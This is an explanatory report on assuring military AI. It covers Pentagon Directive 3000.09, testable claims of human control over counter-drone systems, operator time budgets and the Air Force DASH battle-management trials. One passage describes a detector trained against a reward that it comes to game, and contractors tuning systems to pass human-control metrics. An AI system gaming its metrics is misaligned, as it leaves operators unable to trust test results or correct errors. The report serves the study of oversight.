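# Assuring military AI: acceptance tests, change control and independent audit

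## What does it mean to assure a military AI system, and which rules apply?

Assurance is the engineering practice of collecting evidence that a system will behave as its makers and owners claim, and setting out the reasoning from that evidence so that others can check it. Aviation and nuclear power have relied on it for decades. Armed forces now need it for software that recognises targets, guides weapons onto them, or flags buildings for an officer to examine more closely.

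Armed forces' most common claim about such software is that people stay in control of it. In June 2026, for example, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg News, in a report that NDTV carried, that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This report uses the term "human-control claim" for any statement that a person can understand, direct, refuse or stop what a system does with force. Such a claim may well be true of a given system, but nobody can tell from the statement alone, and a commander who has to rely on the system needs evidence. Most of the public rules on this subject are American, and the main one is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09.

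### Autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and decision aids

There is no agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the Israeli Harpy as an early example, a drone that from the early 1990s could find and destroy radar transmitters by itself. The directive also counts "operator-supervised" weapons as autonomous. These can begin an attack without a person's approval, though a person can stop it.

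A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. With a fire-and-forget missile, for example, the gunner picks the tank and the missile steers itself there. The weapon may also find, track and rank potential targets and time the shot, as long as a person chooses what to attack. That person may choose a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of a certain model. In a case described by Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The definition does not settle whether the swarm may then hunt the tanks one by one.

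A targeting decision aid is software that sifts video, satellite images and other intelligence and gives an analyst a list of likely targets. It does not fire weapons, and a person decides what to do about the targets. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* names Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT as models capable of such work, and cites reports that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran.

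These boundaries depend on how people use a machine as well as on what it can do. The arms maker Anduril sells a drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole mission alone, according to Just Security. The company has marketed it with an operator supervising "on the loop". Yet Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final call on each target, which puts the person "in" the loop and makes the drone, as used, a semi-autonomous weapon. Presumably a change of settings or orders could make the same drone an autonomous weapon. The directive classifies weapons by what their owners intend them to do, which is much harder for a tester to measure than behaviour on a range.

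### Verification, validation and the assurance case

The directive requires "verification and validation" and "developmental and operational test and evaluation", but its glossary defines none of these terms, so this report uses them in their ordinary engineering senses.

Verification checks whether a system meets its written requirements. Validation checks whether a system that meets them does what its users need. Suppose a requirement says that a drone must abandon its attack after ten seconds without contact with its operator. If engineers cut the link and the drone turns away at ten seconds, it passes verification. But a drone flying at 50 metres a second covers 500 metres in that time. If the crew were relying on the rule to keep the drone out of a village 300 metres beyond the point where it lost contact, the requirement was wrong, and only validation would catch the error.

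In a developmental test, the people building the system try out its components, and later the assembled whole, mostly under controlled conditions, to find faults while they are still cheap to fix. In an operational test, ordinary users try the complete system under realistic conditions, preferably with somebody playing a resourceful enemy. The difference matters a good deal for human control, because a stop button that works every time for an engineer waiting to press it may be much less effective for a tired sergeant with four other screens to watch.

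Test results need an argument to connect them to a conclusion. An assurance case is a document that sets out the conclusion (called the claim), the argument and the evidence. The claim might be that a trained operator can stop a certain drone before it strikes, anywhere within its operating envelope (the missions, targets, places and conditions for which its owners have tested and approved it). The argument might be that the operator must notice that the strike is wrong, decide in time and send the command, and that the drone must then obey. The evidence would come from trials of whether operators notice and decide in time, radio measurements of whether the command gets through jamming, and software tests of whether the drone obeys.

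Laying out the case this way lets a critic challenge specific points. She can object that the operators in the trial knew a fault was coming, or that the argument leaves out the operator who is busy with a second drone. An acceptance test also requires the buyer or commander to set the pass rule beforehand and refuse the system if it fails.

The directive sets a standard of "sufficient confidence" without specifying whose confidence is meant or how much is enough. It does not explicitly require an assurance case.

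### What Directive 3000.09 asks

The central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Tests must be realistic and include adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. They must give sufficient confidence that the weapon works as expected, that its failures will be rare and limited, and that it finishes an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that cannot stay within those limits must break off or get the operator's input before continuing. The interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", show them the state of the system, and give them clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The relevant staff must be able to audit the technology and data behind the weapon.

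Several of these demands are testable, or nearly so. For example, a tester can draw a box on a map, jam the drone and see whether it leaves the box. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" is harder to test. Just Security observes that the phrase has no formal or agreed definition, and that the American mission to the United Nations described it in 2016 as deliberately vague because the right level changes with the setting. That is a fair reason not to set one standard for all weapons, since a ship's crew under missile attack has seconds to decide and a staff planning a strike for the next night has hours. But each weapon could still have a definite standard, written down before the test.

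The directive comes fairly close to requiring that. It tells the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for the department's AI ethical principles. The first of those principles says that personnel will exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care", but the directive leaves the requirements to those offices without defining what would count as too little judgment. Programmes must also reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels". The directive sensibly adds that this does not mean never engaging anything, but it does not specify what level is acceptable.

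The directive has a section on testing, which requires developers to check that the AI is robust and that they can rapidly reprogram its algorithms on new data. But the section gives no procedure to follow and no pass mark. NOTUS therefore overstates the gap when it reports that the directive does not cover specific testing protocols for AI, though for a tester's purposes the report is right.

### Who needs senior approval

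Three top officials must approve some autonomous weapons in a senior review before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third reviewer is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding. In the first review, the officials look at the design, test plans and a preliminary legal review. In the second, they must verify that tests have taken place, that the legal review is complete, and that the interface, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated to allow" appropriate human judgment. A substantially modified weapon needs a new review, and the Deputy Secretary can waive the requirement in cases of urgent military need.

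The directive exempts a good many weapons from this review and leaves other systems out of its scope altogether.

| System | Does the directive apply? | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon outside the exemptions below | Yes | Yes, before development and before fielding |
| Operator-supervised weapon that defends a staffed base or crewed platform against sudden or massed attack, and engages only materiel (equipment, not people) | Yes | No |
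| Operator-supervised weapon that defends deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, and engages only materiel | Yes | No |
| Autonomous weapon that applies only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel | Yes | No |
| Semi-autonomous weapon with no intended autonomous mode | Yes | No |
| Cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions | No | No |
| Software that is not a weapon system | No | No |

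The directive requires testing for every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon it covers, including those exempt from senior review, regardless of how the department buys them. Programmes are also supposed to document why they think an exemption applies.

Outsiders cannot learn from official statements which weapons have passed the review or whether any has failed, so it is hard to say how the review works in practice. Before the 2023 revision, FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reported that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process, although the directive had been in force since 2012. Its source was Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision. After the revision, a spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous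 weapon reviews* (2023).

### No human in the loop, and no rule for the tools that advise

Directive 3000.09 defines weapons that choose and attack targets without further human intervention, and sets out the steps for getting one approved. On the day of its release, Horowitz told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). A defence official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", but that phrase does not occur in the text. Just Security reads the directive as not currently authorising any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, which is fair in that none may go ahead without approval. It adds that the Pentagon has never explicitly denied deploying one.

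The official may still be describing the department's practice correctly. But that practice can change without anyone amending the directive, and a test of compliance with the directive would not detect the change.

The gap is wider for decision aids, because the directive "does not apply" to systems "that are not weapon systems". Where the line falls is open to argument. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes autonomy used for "cuing potential targets to operators", so it plainly covers recognition software inside a missile launcher. A program at headquarters that sends a target list to many launchers does much the same work, but on a natural reading it falls outside the definition. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This seems the stronger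 position on scope, because if a wrong entry on the list leads to a strike, where the software ran makes little difference to the people hit.

A mistaken American strike on a girls' school in Iran shows how much a targeting decision can depend on the information given to the person making it. NOTUS reports that the military had labelled the school as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data, and Bloomberg reports an estimate of 120 children killed. Neither account establishes that an AI tool chose the target. However, a person who approves a target using outdated data still counts as a human in the loop.

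Softer rules do cover decision aids. In 2021 the Pentagon circulated a memo with six tenets of responsible AI, including verification and real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials on ten AI projects, including tools for identifying targets and for tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on four of the projects said their requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some of them were at an early stage. But the director of the review pointed out that the tenets are a memo and "not a department instruction", so projects are not required to follow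 them.

According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Australia's coalition partners use three different policy formulations. Britain's own policy, JSP 936, covers AI across defence, not only in weapons.

### The position in late 2026

The 2023 directive is due for replacement. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated directive and ordered annual reviews after that. News and web searches on 4 December found no updated text and no official statement that it is late. This is only weak evidence that no update exists, since search indexes can lag by months and the Pentagon may issue a revision without announcing it. Until a new version is found, the January 2023 directive is the one to use.

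Work on other plans has continued. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a schedule for a new four-star headquarters for drones and robotics, which is to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. The deadlines it lists concern career fields, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander, but not the directive.

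The memorandum hints at what the update might contain. It calls for military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and rigorously tested, and for agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed", but does not specify who must act or how soon. Read literally, this would include a correction made after a system had destroyed the wrong building. The memorandum never uses the words "human judgment", and its only reference to human oversight criticizes America's competitors for neglecting it. It does not require the update to keep the old phrase, though it does not order its removal.

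Another part of the memorandum may matter more for decision aids. It ordered a governance policy for AI in national security systems, also within 90 days, and standard test methods within 120 days. It ordered a classified annex as well, so outsiders may never see some of the rules.

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked the Pentagon how the update would prevent friendly fire involving either weapons or targeting recommendations. He doubted that 90 days was enough for proper analysis. According to NOTUS, the Senate's draft defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and forbid the use of AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not define those levels. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* discusses these congressional efforts in the context of the Pentagon's dispute with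 Anthropic, which had refused to remove contract terms against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons.

In April 2026 the US military approved a revision of its targeting doctrine, the manual on how American forces decide what to attack. It did not announce the change, which Bloomberg reported in late June. The document is unclassified but unpublished, so outsiders depend on the passages Bloomberg quoted. A new chapter on the future contrasts today's systems, "in which a human initiates actions", with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns against over-reliance on AI output and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide them.

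The chapter is a forecast, so it doesn't contradict the official who told Bloomberg that a human is currently always in the loop. But monitoring an action is a different job from initiating it, and a test showing that people can do one is little evidence that they can do the other.

### Where assurance can go wrong

Checking a human-control claim under these rules raises three problems. The first is that the claim may be too vague for a test to disprove. Unless someone has defined beforehand what too little human judgment would look like, an operator who approves every target in two seconds and one who studies each for ten minutes both satisfy the claim, and a test can show only that somebody pressed the button.

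A test result can also go out of date. It applies only to the version tested, with its particular model, data and settings, and to the enemy the testers imagined. Software changes every few weeks and enemies change their camouflage, so a certificate issued in March may no longer apply in June.

The people who check a weapon may also depend on the people they check. Under the directive, senior officials of the department that wants the weapon decide whether it is ready, on the advice of a working group made up entirely of government employees and serving officers. A Senate proposal would bring testers and users even closer. It would create a robotics command with its own budget line and its own authority to run operational tests, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

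## How can a claim of human control be turned into a test that a system can fail?

The central demand of Directive 3000.09 is for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a tester cannot measure as written. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which advises the government teams that test AI systems during development, states that this requirement "will need to be specified as a testable hypothesis", but does not provide the wording. A hypothesis is testable if some possible result would contradict it. Writing one means stating the claim precisely, breaking it into conditions that must all hold, and setting the measures and pass criteria before the test.

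### Stating the claim

In an illustrative case with invented figures, a crew defends an airbase with a system that detects small aircraft, labels each one hostile or friendly, and launches interceptors at the hostile ones. The owner claims that the system is under human control because the operator approves every engagement.

The claim that a human approves every engagement is true even if the operator taps "approve" at every red symbol. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that such an operator may lack the information or the options to influence what happens. So the claim has to describe what the operator can achieve. A better claim would be that a trained operator facing up to six aircraft at once can recognise one that the system has wrongly labelled hostile and refuse to fire at it, while still approving fire on the real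 attackers in time to stop them. A crew could fail a test of this claim because it specifies the operator, her workload and the error she has to catch.

She can refuse a wrong engagement only if five conditions hold. The screen must show whatever distinguishes the mislabelled aircraft from a real attacker, such as its identification signal. She must have enough time to look and enough skill to draw the right conclusion. She must have the authority to refuse without first asking a superior. And her refusal must take effect while it can still change the outcome, which for an interceptor without an abort command means before launch.

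In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) also treat time, information and awareness of the situation as conditions of control. They warn that when a design gives a person a decision without these, she becomes the scapegoat for the designer's mistake.

Human control requires all five conditions, so a good score on one cannot make up for a bad score on another. An excellent display does not help an operator who has no time to read it. If each condition holds in 95% of cases and failures are independent, all five hold together in about 77% of cases (0.95⁵). A programme therefore needs to test the whole sequence as well as each condition.

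### Nine seconds per drone

The time condition requires calculating how long the crew has to make a judgment. In the illustrative case, the radar detects a drone 5 km away, flying straight at the base at 50 metres a second, and the crew must stop it before it comes within 1 km. The drone covers the 4 km to that limit in 80 seconds. The system takes 12 seconds to confirm the detection and put a labelled symbol on the screen, and an interceptor takes 15 seconds from approval to impact. That leaves 53 seconds for human judgment, during which the drone flies from 4.4 km to 1.75 km away from the base.

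More generally, if the system detects a drone at distance D and must stop it at distance d, and the drone flies at speed v, the time for judgment is

t = (D − d) / v − (detection time) − (engagement time)

An operator who handles n drones one after another has t/n for each. With six drones, that is 53/6, or 8.8 seconds. This assumes that several interceptors can fly at once. If the launcher could guide only one at a time, six engagements would take 90 seconds, and the system would fail however quickly the operator worked.

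"The operator approves every engagement" now means that she has nine seconds for each one. In that time she has to find the next symbol, read its label, check the label against other evidence, decide, and press a button. The next section covers studies of whether people can do this reliably.

Even nine seconds per drone may be too long an estimate, because the clock should start when the evidence arrives. Suppose the camera cannot tell a drone from a light aircraft until it is 3 km away. The drone then covers the 1,250 metres to the last point for approval in 25 seconds, which leaves about four seconds for each of six drones. Higher speed cuts the time even more. If the drones fly at 100 metres a second, the original 53 seconds shrink to 13, or about two seconds for each of the six.

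The same formula can set limits on use. If trials found that operators need 15 seconds to catch a wrong label reliably, one operator could handle up to three drones flying at 50 metres a second, and the operating envelope should include that limit. To handle six, an army could add a second operator or buy a radar that detects drones at about 6.9 km, but telling the operator to concentrate harder would not be enough.

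The designers also have to decide what the weapon does when the operator runs out of time to approve an engagement. If it holds its fire, a drone may get through. If it fires anyway, the claim that the operator approves every engagement is false. The system is then what the Department of Defense's directive calls an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which must let a person intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The designers could honestly claim that kind of supervision instead, and it may be the better design for a base under mass attack. The test would then be whether the operator can notice and stop a wrong engagement already under way, and somebody would first have to define unacceptable damage.

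### Measures, thresholds and pass rules

A measure is what the tester records. A threshold is the value that a single trial must reach. The pass rule turns the results of many trials into a decision to accept or refuse the system. The table gives all three for the counter-drone crew, again with invented figures.

| Condition | Measure | Threshold in one trial | Scenario | Pass rule | What would count as failure |
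|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | When the screen shows the evidence against a wrong label | Within 12 seconds of detection | A friendly plane labelled hostile, at dusk and in haze | 95% of trials | The evidence appears after the last moment for a decision |
| Time | Time from the symbols' appearance to the last decision | 53 seconds | Six aircraft at once, late in a long shift | 95% of trials | An aircraft passes 1.75 km without a decision |
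| Skill | The operator's decision on each aircraft | Refuses the friendly plane and approves the attackers | The same six aircraft with no time limit | 95% of trials | She approves the friendly plane with all the evidence in front of her |
| Authority | Whether her refusal stands by itself | No second approval | A superior on the radio urges her to fire | Every trial | She asks permission to refuse, and gets an answer too late |
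| Effective control | Time from her abort order to the interceptor turning away | 2 seconds | A friendly signal appears 5 seconds after launch, under jamming | 99% of trials | The screen confirms the abort but the interceptor flies on |
| All five together | Refusals, approvals and launches | Every decision correct and in time | Six aircraft, one or more mislabelled, under jamming | 90% of wrong labels refused, 95% of attackers approved in time, no launch without approval | The crew misses any one of the three figures |

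The last row gives the pass rule for the whole claim. It requires both percentages because an operator who refuses everything catches every wrong label but also lets every attacker through. If the crew misses either figure, the buyer rejects the system, or accepts it for fewer drones and retests it at that load. A later section covers the statistics of how many trials are needed to trust a figure such as 90%.

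Testing operators' skill without a time limit helps to explain a failure. If a crew catches 95% of wrong labels with no time limit but 60% under time pressure, the operators know how to recognise a friendly plane, and the army should look first at the number of drones per operator.

The procedure also works for a decision aid, where the point of no return might be the moment a strike order leaves headquarters. A staff of four who check 200 suggested targets in an eight-hour shift can give each target just under ten minutes of one person's time. NOTUS cited a pace of 1,000 attacks in 24 hours for the opening of the Iran campaign, which would have given a single approver 86 seconds per attack. Presumably there were many approvers, but anyone who claims human control should say how many.

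### Does the decision depend on the right facts?

A crew could reach these percentages by using a shortcut. If the friendly planes in the trials always came from the north, operators would soon learn to refuse anything from the north. They would look very skilled until a change in the wind made friendly planes approach from another direction.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out two necessary conditions for "meaningful human control", a phrase common in the international debate on autonomous weapons. One condition, tracking, requires the people and machines together to respond "demonstrably and verifiably" to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the facts that bear on them. They adapt the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. An officer's method for checking whether children are present at a target tracks the truth if it would report children when they are there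 and would not report them when they are absent. A method that always answers "no children" is right whenever there are none, but it does not track the truth because it would give the same answer if children were there. They also describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was in fact detecting snow in the background.

A tester can turn this into paired trials. In two trials, the aircraft have the same course, speed and height, but only one sends a valid friendly signal. The operator passes the pair only if she refuses that aircraft and approves the other. Someone who approves everything gets half of the individual trials right but none of the pairs. Other pairs can differ only in something irrelevant, such as the direction of approach, and her decision should then stay the same. Paired trials therefore measure the information and skill conditions in a way that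 a plain success rate does not.

The other condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may hold her responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case where nobody qualifies. The programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that commanders will take care of its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. If a tester asked only whether the limits were known and whether someone felt responsible, both answers would be yes. The tester should therefore identify one person who is meant to meet the condition, have that person predict what the system will do in a dozen awkward cases, and compare the predictions with the results.

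In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) propose four "actionable properties" to bring tracking and tracing closer to engineering. The most useful one for an acceptance test is that a person should have no more authority than she has ability to use, and no more responsibility than authority. They count time as part of ability, and give the example of an automated car that alerts its driver at the last second. A lieutenant who must answer for every wrong engagement, but gets nine seconds for each, may well have more responsibility than ability. This property covers the time, skill and authority conditions, so a tester should assess them together.

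Their other properties add tests that the time budget leaves out. The system needs an explicit domain of use that states where it can operate and where it ought not to. This is close to an operating envelope, and a tester can check whether the weapon stays inside it. People and machines need compatible models of the situation and of each other's limits, so a tester can pause a run and ask the operator what the system will do next. Finally, each action of the machine must be linked to the human decisions behind it. A tester can pick an engagement at random and check whether an outsider can work out from the logs who decided what.

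People can also exercise control before the last 53 seconds. Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish real-time control from prior control, where people make the moral decision beforehand. Prior control gives them longer to think, but with older information. The base commander might close the airspace the evening before and order the crew to treat any aircraft in one sector as hostile. The operator's nine seconds would then matter less. The test would have to check whether the closure works, whether pilots know about it, and whether the weapon stays within the sector. It is hard to say how far prior control can extend. Van Diggelen and colleagues argue that a torpedo carries out its crew's decision when it hits the ship they chose, but this is less clear for an uncrewed boat told to attack whatever it classifies as a threat.

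The same disagreement runs through the debate on weapons in general. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss Roorda, who holds that commanders keep control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before deployment, and others, including Asaro, who insist on a human decision close in time to each attack. They side with neither view, accepting that control can work at a distance but doubting that present procedures ensure that commanders understand the weapon. They also report the International Committee of the Red Cross's conclusion that states broadly agree on the need for human control over the critical functions of weapons, though this falls short of agreement on how to measure it.

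*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes dropping the word "control" altogether, arguing that control conflicts with autonomy even among people, since a subordinate commander has freedom to act. The comparison with delegation is fair, but a commander who delegates to a captain has usually seen her trained and examined. Even if the word changes, someone still has to test whether the machine stays within its orders.

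### What the Pentagon's guidebook offers

The Department of Defense's guidebook is most helpful on what to measure in the operator. It summarises a framework from the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office with 13 concepts for testing how people and AI systems work together, and recommends a test action for each. Several fit the conditions above:

- Testers should assess how well users can predict the system's behaviour, and whether they know its limits.
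- They should measure situational awareness by more than the users' own reports.
- They should check that users can understand the information during realistic spikes in workload.
- They should judge the quality of training on representative troops, and not on engineers, contractors or "golden" crews.

When a person monitors an AI system to stop bad behaviour, the guidebook tells testers to measure delays and the timeliness of information. Monitoring has to work when the person is overloaded, tired or bored. A counter-drone crew may well see only birds for three weeks before the first attack, and a test that lasts one eventful morning would not show whether monitoring holds up over such a wait.

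One of the 13 concepts is trust. The guidebook defines an operator's trust as properly calibrated when her "reliance on the system matches the system's performance". Relying too much is automation bias, and relying too little is algorithm aversion. The guidebook recommends measuring trust across operational conditions. For example, if the labels are right 90% of the time by day and 60% at dusk, but the crew accepts 90% of them at both times, the crew is trusting the system too much at dusk.

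An acceptance test should score calibration case by case, checking whether operators accept the right labels and reject the wrong ones. Comparing only the averages can hide poor decisions. If the crew accepted a random 60% of labels at dusk, its reliance would match the system's 60% accuracy, but it would make the right decision only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% if it accepted every label.

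The guidebook says that metrics for human-machine teaming, which it treats as more than using a machine as a tool, "are still evolving". It proposes measuring whether people and machines have a consistent view of the situation, how they hand tasks to each other, and how the team divides its resources. For a team with six drones, attention may be the scarcest of those resources. Testers can already measure workload, stress and situational awareness with established methods. But the guidebook reports no ready-made measurements for two of its 13 concepts (the effect of AI explanations, and unexpected behaviour that emerges from interaction), and it says several others need new survey scales.

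The guidebook also warns that a team may reach the right result for a bad reason. An operator who refuses to engage a friendly plane because she has confused it with another symbol is right only by luck, and the tester can find this out only by asking her or recording where she looked. This matters because, according to the guidebook, physical tests are likely to cover only a small part of the conditions in which a system will operate.

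The guidebook gives detailed guidance for developmental testing but no pass mark for human judgment. It states that quantifiable metrics "are not well established" for the department's AI ethical principles. A programme could follow every recommendation on trust and report the results carefully without establishing whether they were good enough.

### Can a number show that someone is in control?

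Some critics would object that control over killing is a moral and legal relation, and that a timed test cannot show who should answer for a death. There is a good deal of support for this objection in the theories themselves. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that deciding which moral reasons are relevant is itself a moral question, so people can accept tracking as a condition and still disagree about whether a particular system meets it. They also describe a commander who carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon she knows cannot comply with the laws of war. Both tracking and tracing hold, because the weapon does what she wants and she is plainly responsible, and she might well pass the acceptance test too.

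Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues regard the properties they propose for human control as necessary but not sufficient, and think that deciding how much of each is enough takes a "thorough qualitative and situated analysis". Van Diggelen and colleagues say a simple checklist cannot capture the design of human control.

All of this limits what a pass can establish, but it gives little reason to doubt a failure. If the abort command arrives after impact, the operator cannot stop the engagement, whichever philosophical account of control is right. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that a system which completely lacks any one of their properties is not under meaningful human control. An acceptance test can therefore refute a claim of human control more securely than it can prove one. A sensible certificate would list the conditions in which the crew met the pass rule and leave lawfulness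 to the weapons legal review.

In practice, designers may build systems to score well on the metric. The Department of Defense's guidebook gives the example of a hypothetical chemical-weapon detector whose maker is rewarded for detecting attacks. Training then penalises missed attacks so heavily that false alarms multiply, and the detector may become useless on a real mission. Under a nine-second rule, a maker of counter-drone systems could similarly preselect the "approve" button, or hide doubtful aircraft from the operator so that she has fewer to judge. Either change would improve her decision times while reducing her control.

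Several measures make a metric for human control harder to game. Scoring refusals and approvals together removes the reward for simply going faster. Testers can keep the scenarios from the contractor, use ordinary crews, and include what the guidebook calls free-play testing, where participants do not follow a script. They should also count the aircraft that the software never showed to the operator. A contractor could still game the metric, particularly after several rounds of tests, when it can guess the next one. But without a metric for human control, designers would build to the metrics they have for speed, range and price.

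### Who decides how good is good enough?

The Department of Defense's directive divides this decision among several offices. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for the performance of autonomy in weapons, which seem to concern the machine more than its operator. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees standards for realistic operational tests. The directive does not specify who sets the number of wrong labels an operator must catch for a given weapon.

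It does give a basis for the decision. Before development, the officials in the senior review check that there are plans to test the weapon to "a sufficient standard consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement". That seems right, and it means the threshold should start from the harm an unintended engagement could cause.

Suppose the counter-drone system will label 1,000 aircraft hostile during a deployment, and 20 of those labels (2%) will be wrong. If the commander will accept at most two wrong engagements, the operators must catch at least 18 of the 20 errors, so the test could set its threshold at 90%. In general, with N labels, an error rate q and at most w acceptable wrong engagements, the operators must catch at least a share 1 − w/(Nq) of the errors. If the machine's error rate rises to 4%, the same operators must catch 95%. The calculation assumes that the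 errors seeded in the test are as hard to spot as real ones, which the testers would have to justify.

Choosing the number w is a judgment about lives, and an engineer has no special authority to make it. The Department of Defense's guidebook says that developers generally cannot identify the acceptable limits of error for themselves. The commander who will use the weapon is better placed, because she knows what lies under the flight path and what a missed drone would hit. But she also wants the weapon, so she should not decide alone. Lawyers should be able to rule out thresholds that would violate the law of war, and an official outside the programme should approve the figure and the reasons for it before the first trial.

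The order matters because the results may be disappointing. Suppose the operators catch only 70% of the wrong labels. The commander can then expect six wrong engagements instead of two, unless the developer cuts the machine's error rate from 2% to below 0.7% or the army gives each operator fewer drones. She might have good reasons to accept six if the drones are killing people every night, but she should have to put the new number in writing, under her own name, and explain why the original number was too low.

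## How well do people supervise AI when decisions come fast?

A commander who requires operators to catch 90% of a machine's wrong labels needs evidence that people can do it, especially with nine seconds per label. That evidence is limited because military trials with serving personnel have mostly measured how fast people work with the software, while experiments on whether people catch its mistakes have mostly used students and the general public. The best-documented failures happened in real wars, under uncontrolled conditions.

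Automation bias can lead an operator to act on a wrong alert, or to fail to act because no alert came. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, can be just as deadly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The US Navy's investigation supports a narrower version, in which the system's data showed the aircraft climbing while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

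### The Air Force's DASH trials

Since 2025 the US Air Force has run trials in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software companies get a week or two to write a tool for one step of battle management. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, then work through simulated problems with and without the tool. In the first trial the average decision time fell seven-fold and the software found three times as many valid solutions, according to an official quoted by AFCEA, a military communications association. He said the machine's errors were "on par with human error".

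The second trial, in July 2025, involved matching weapons to targets. Human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three plans and the software took about eight seconds to produce ten, a general told reporters, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). That is about 400 times as many plans per minute. But the colonel in charge of the programme put the speed-up at only sixteen-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, so the figure depends heavily on what is counted.

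The general also said that some of the machine's plans would not have worked, though he did not say how many. The colonel said that about 70% of one company's recommendations were valid and that a single fix to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives the general's example of a typical error, choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud, which a reviewer would notice only by checking the weather.

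Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. An operator who read every one would have had about 0.6 seconds for each. The software ranked its solutions, so operators presumably read only the first few, which is reasonable. The most important figure is therefore how often they accept a wrong top recommendation, and the Air Force has not published it.

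In the third trial, in September 2025, operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took about 19 minutes to write a plan, and 48% of their plans were viable. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, according to DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, an article from the US military's news service. The Air Force judged the plans itself. It gave a figure only for the best tool, so it is hard to say how many unusable plans the others produced.

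The comparison also favoured the AI tools. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), the colonel said the organisers had deliberately put the operators under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. The company with the 97% score had reformatted all the briefing data beforehand so that its software could process it. He said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and writing such plans is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

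Even a fair comparison would not show how well people supervise the software. That would require knowing what the operators did with the 3% of plans that were not viable. The Air Force evidently wanted similar information. In the solicitation for a DASH trial of this planning step, posted on BidNet Direct, it asks how many decision opportunities are "recognized/missed". Neither DVIDS nor Breaking Defense reports an answer.

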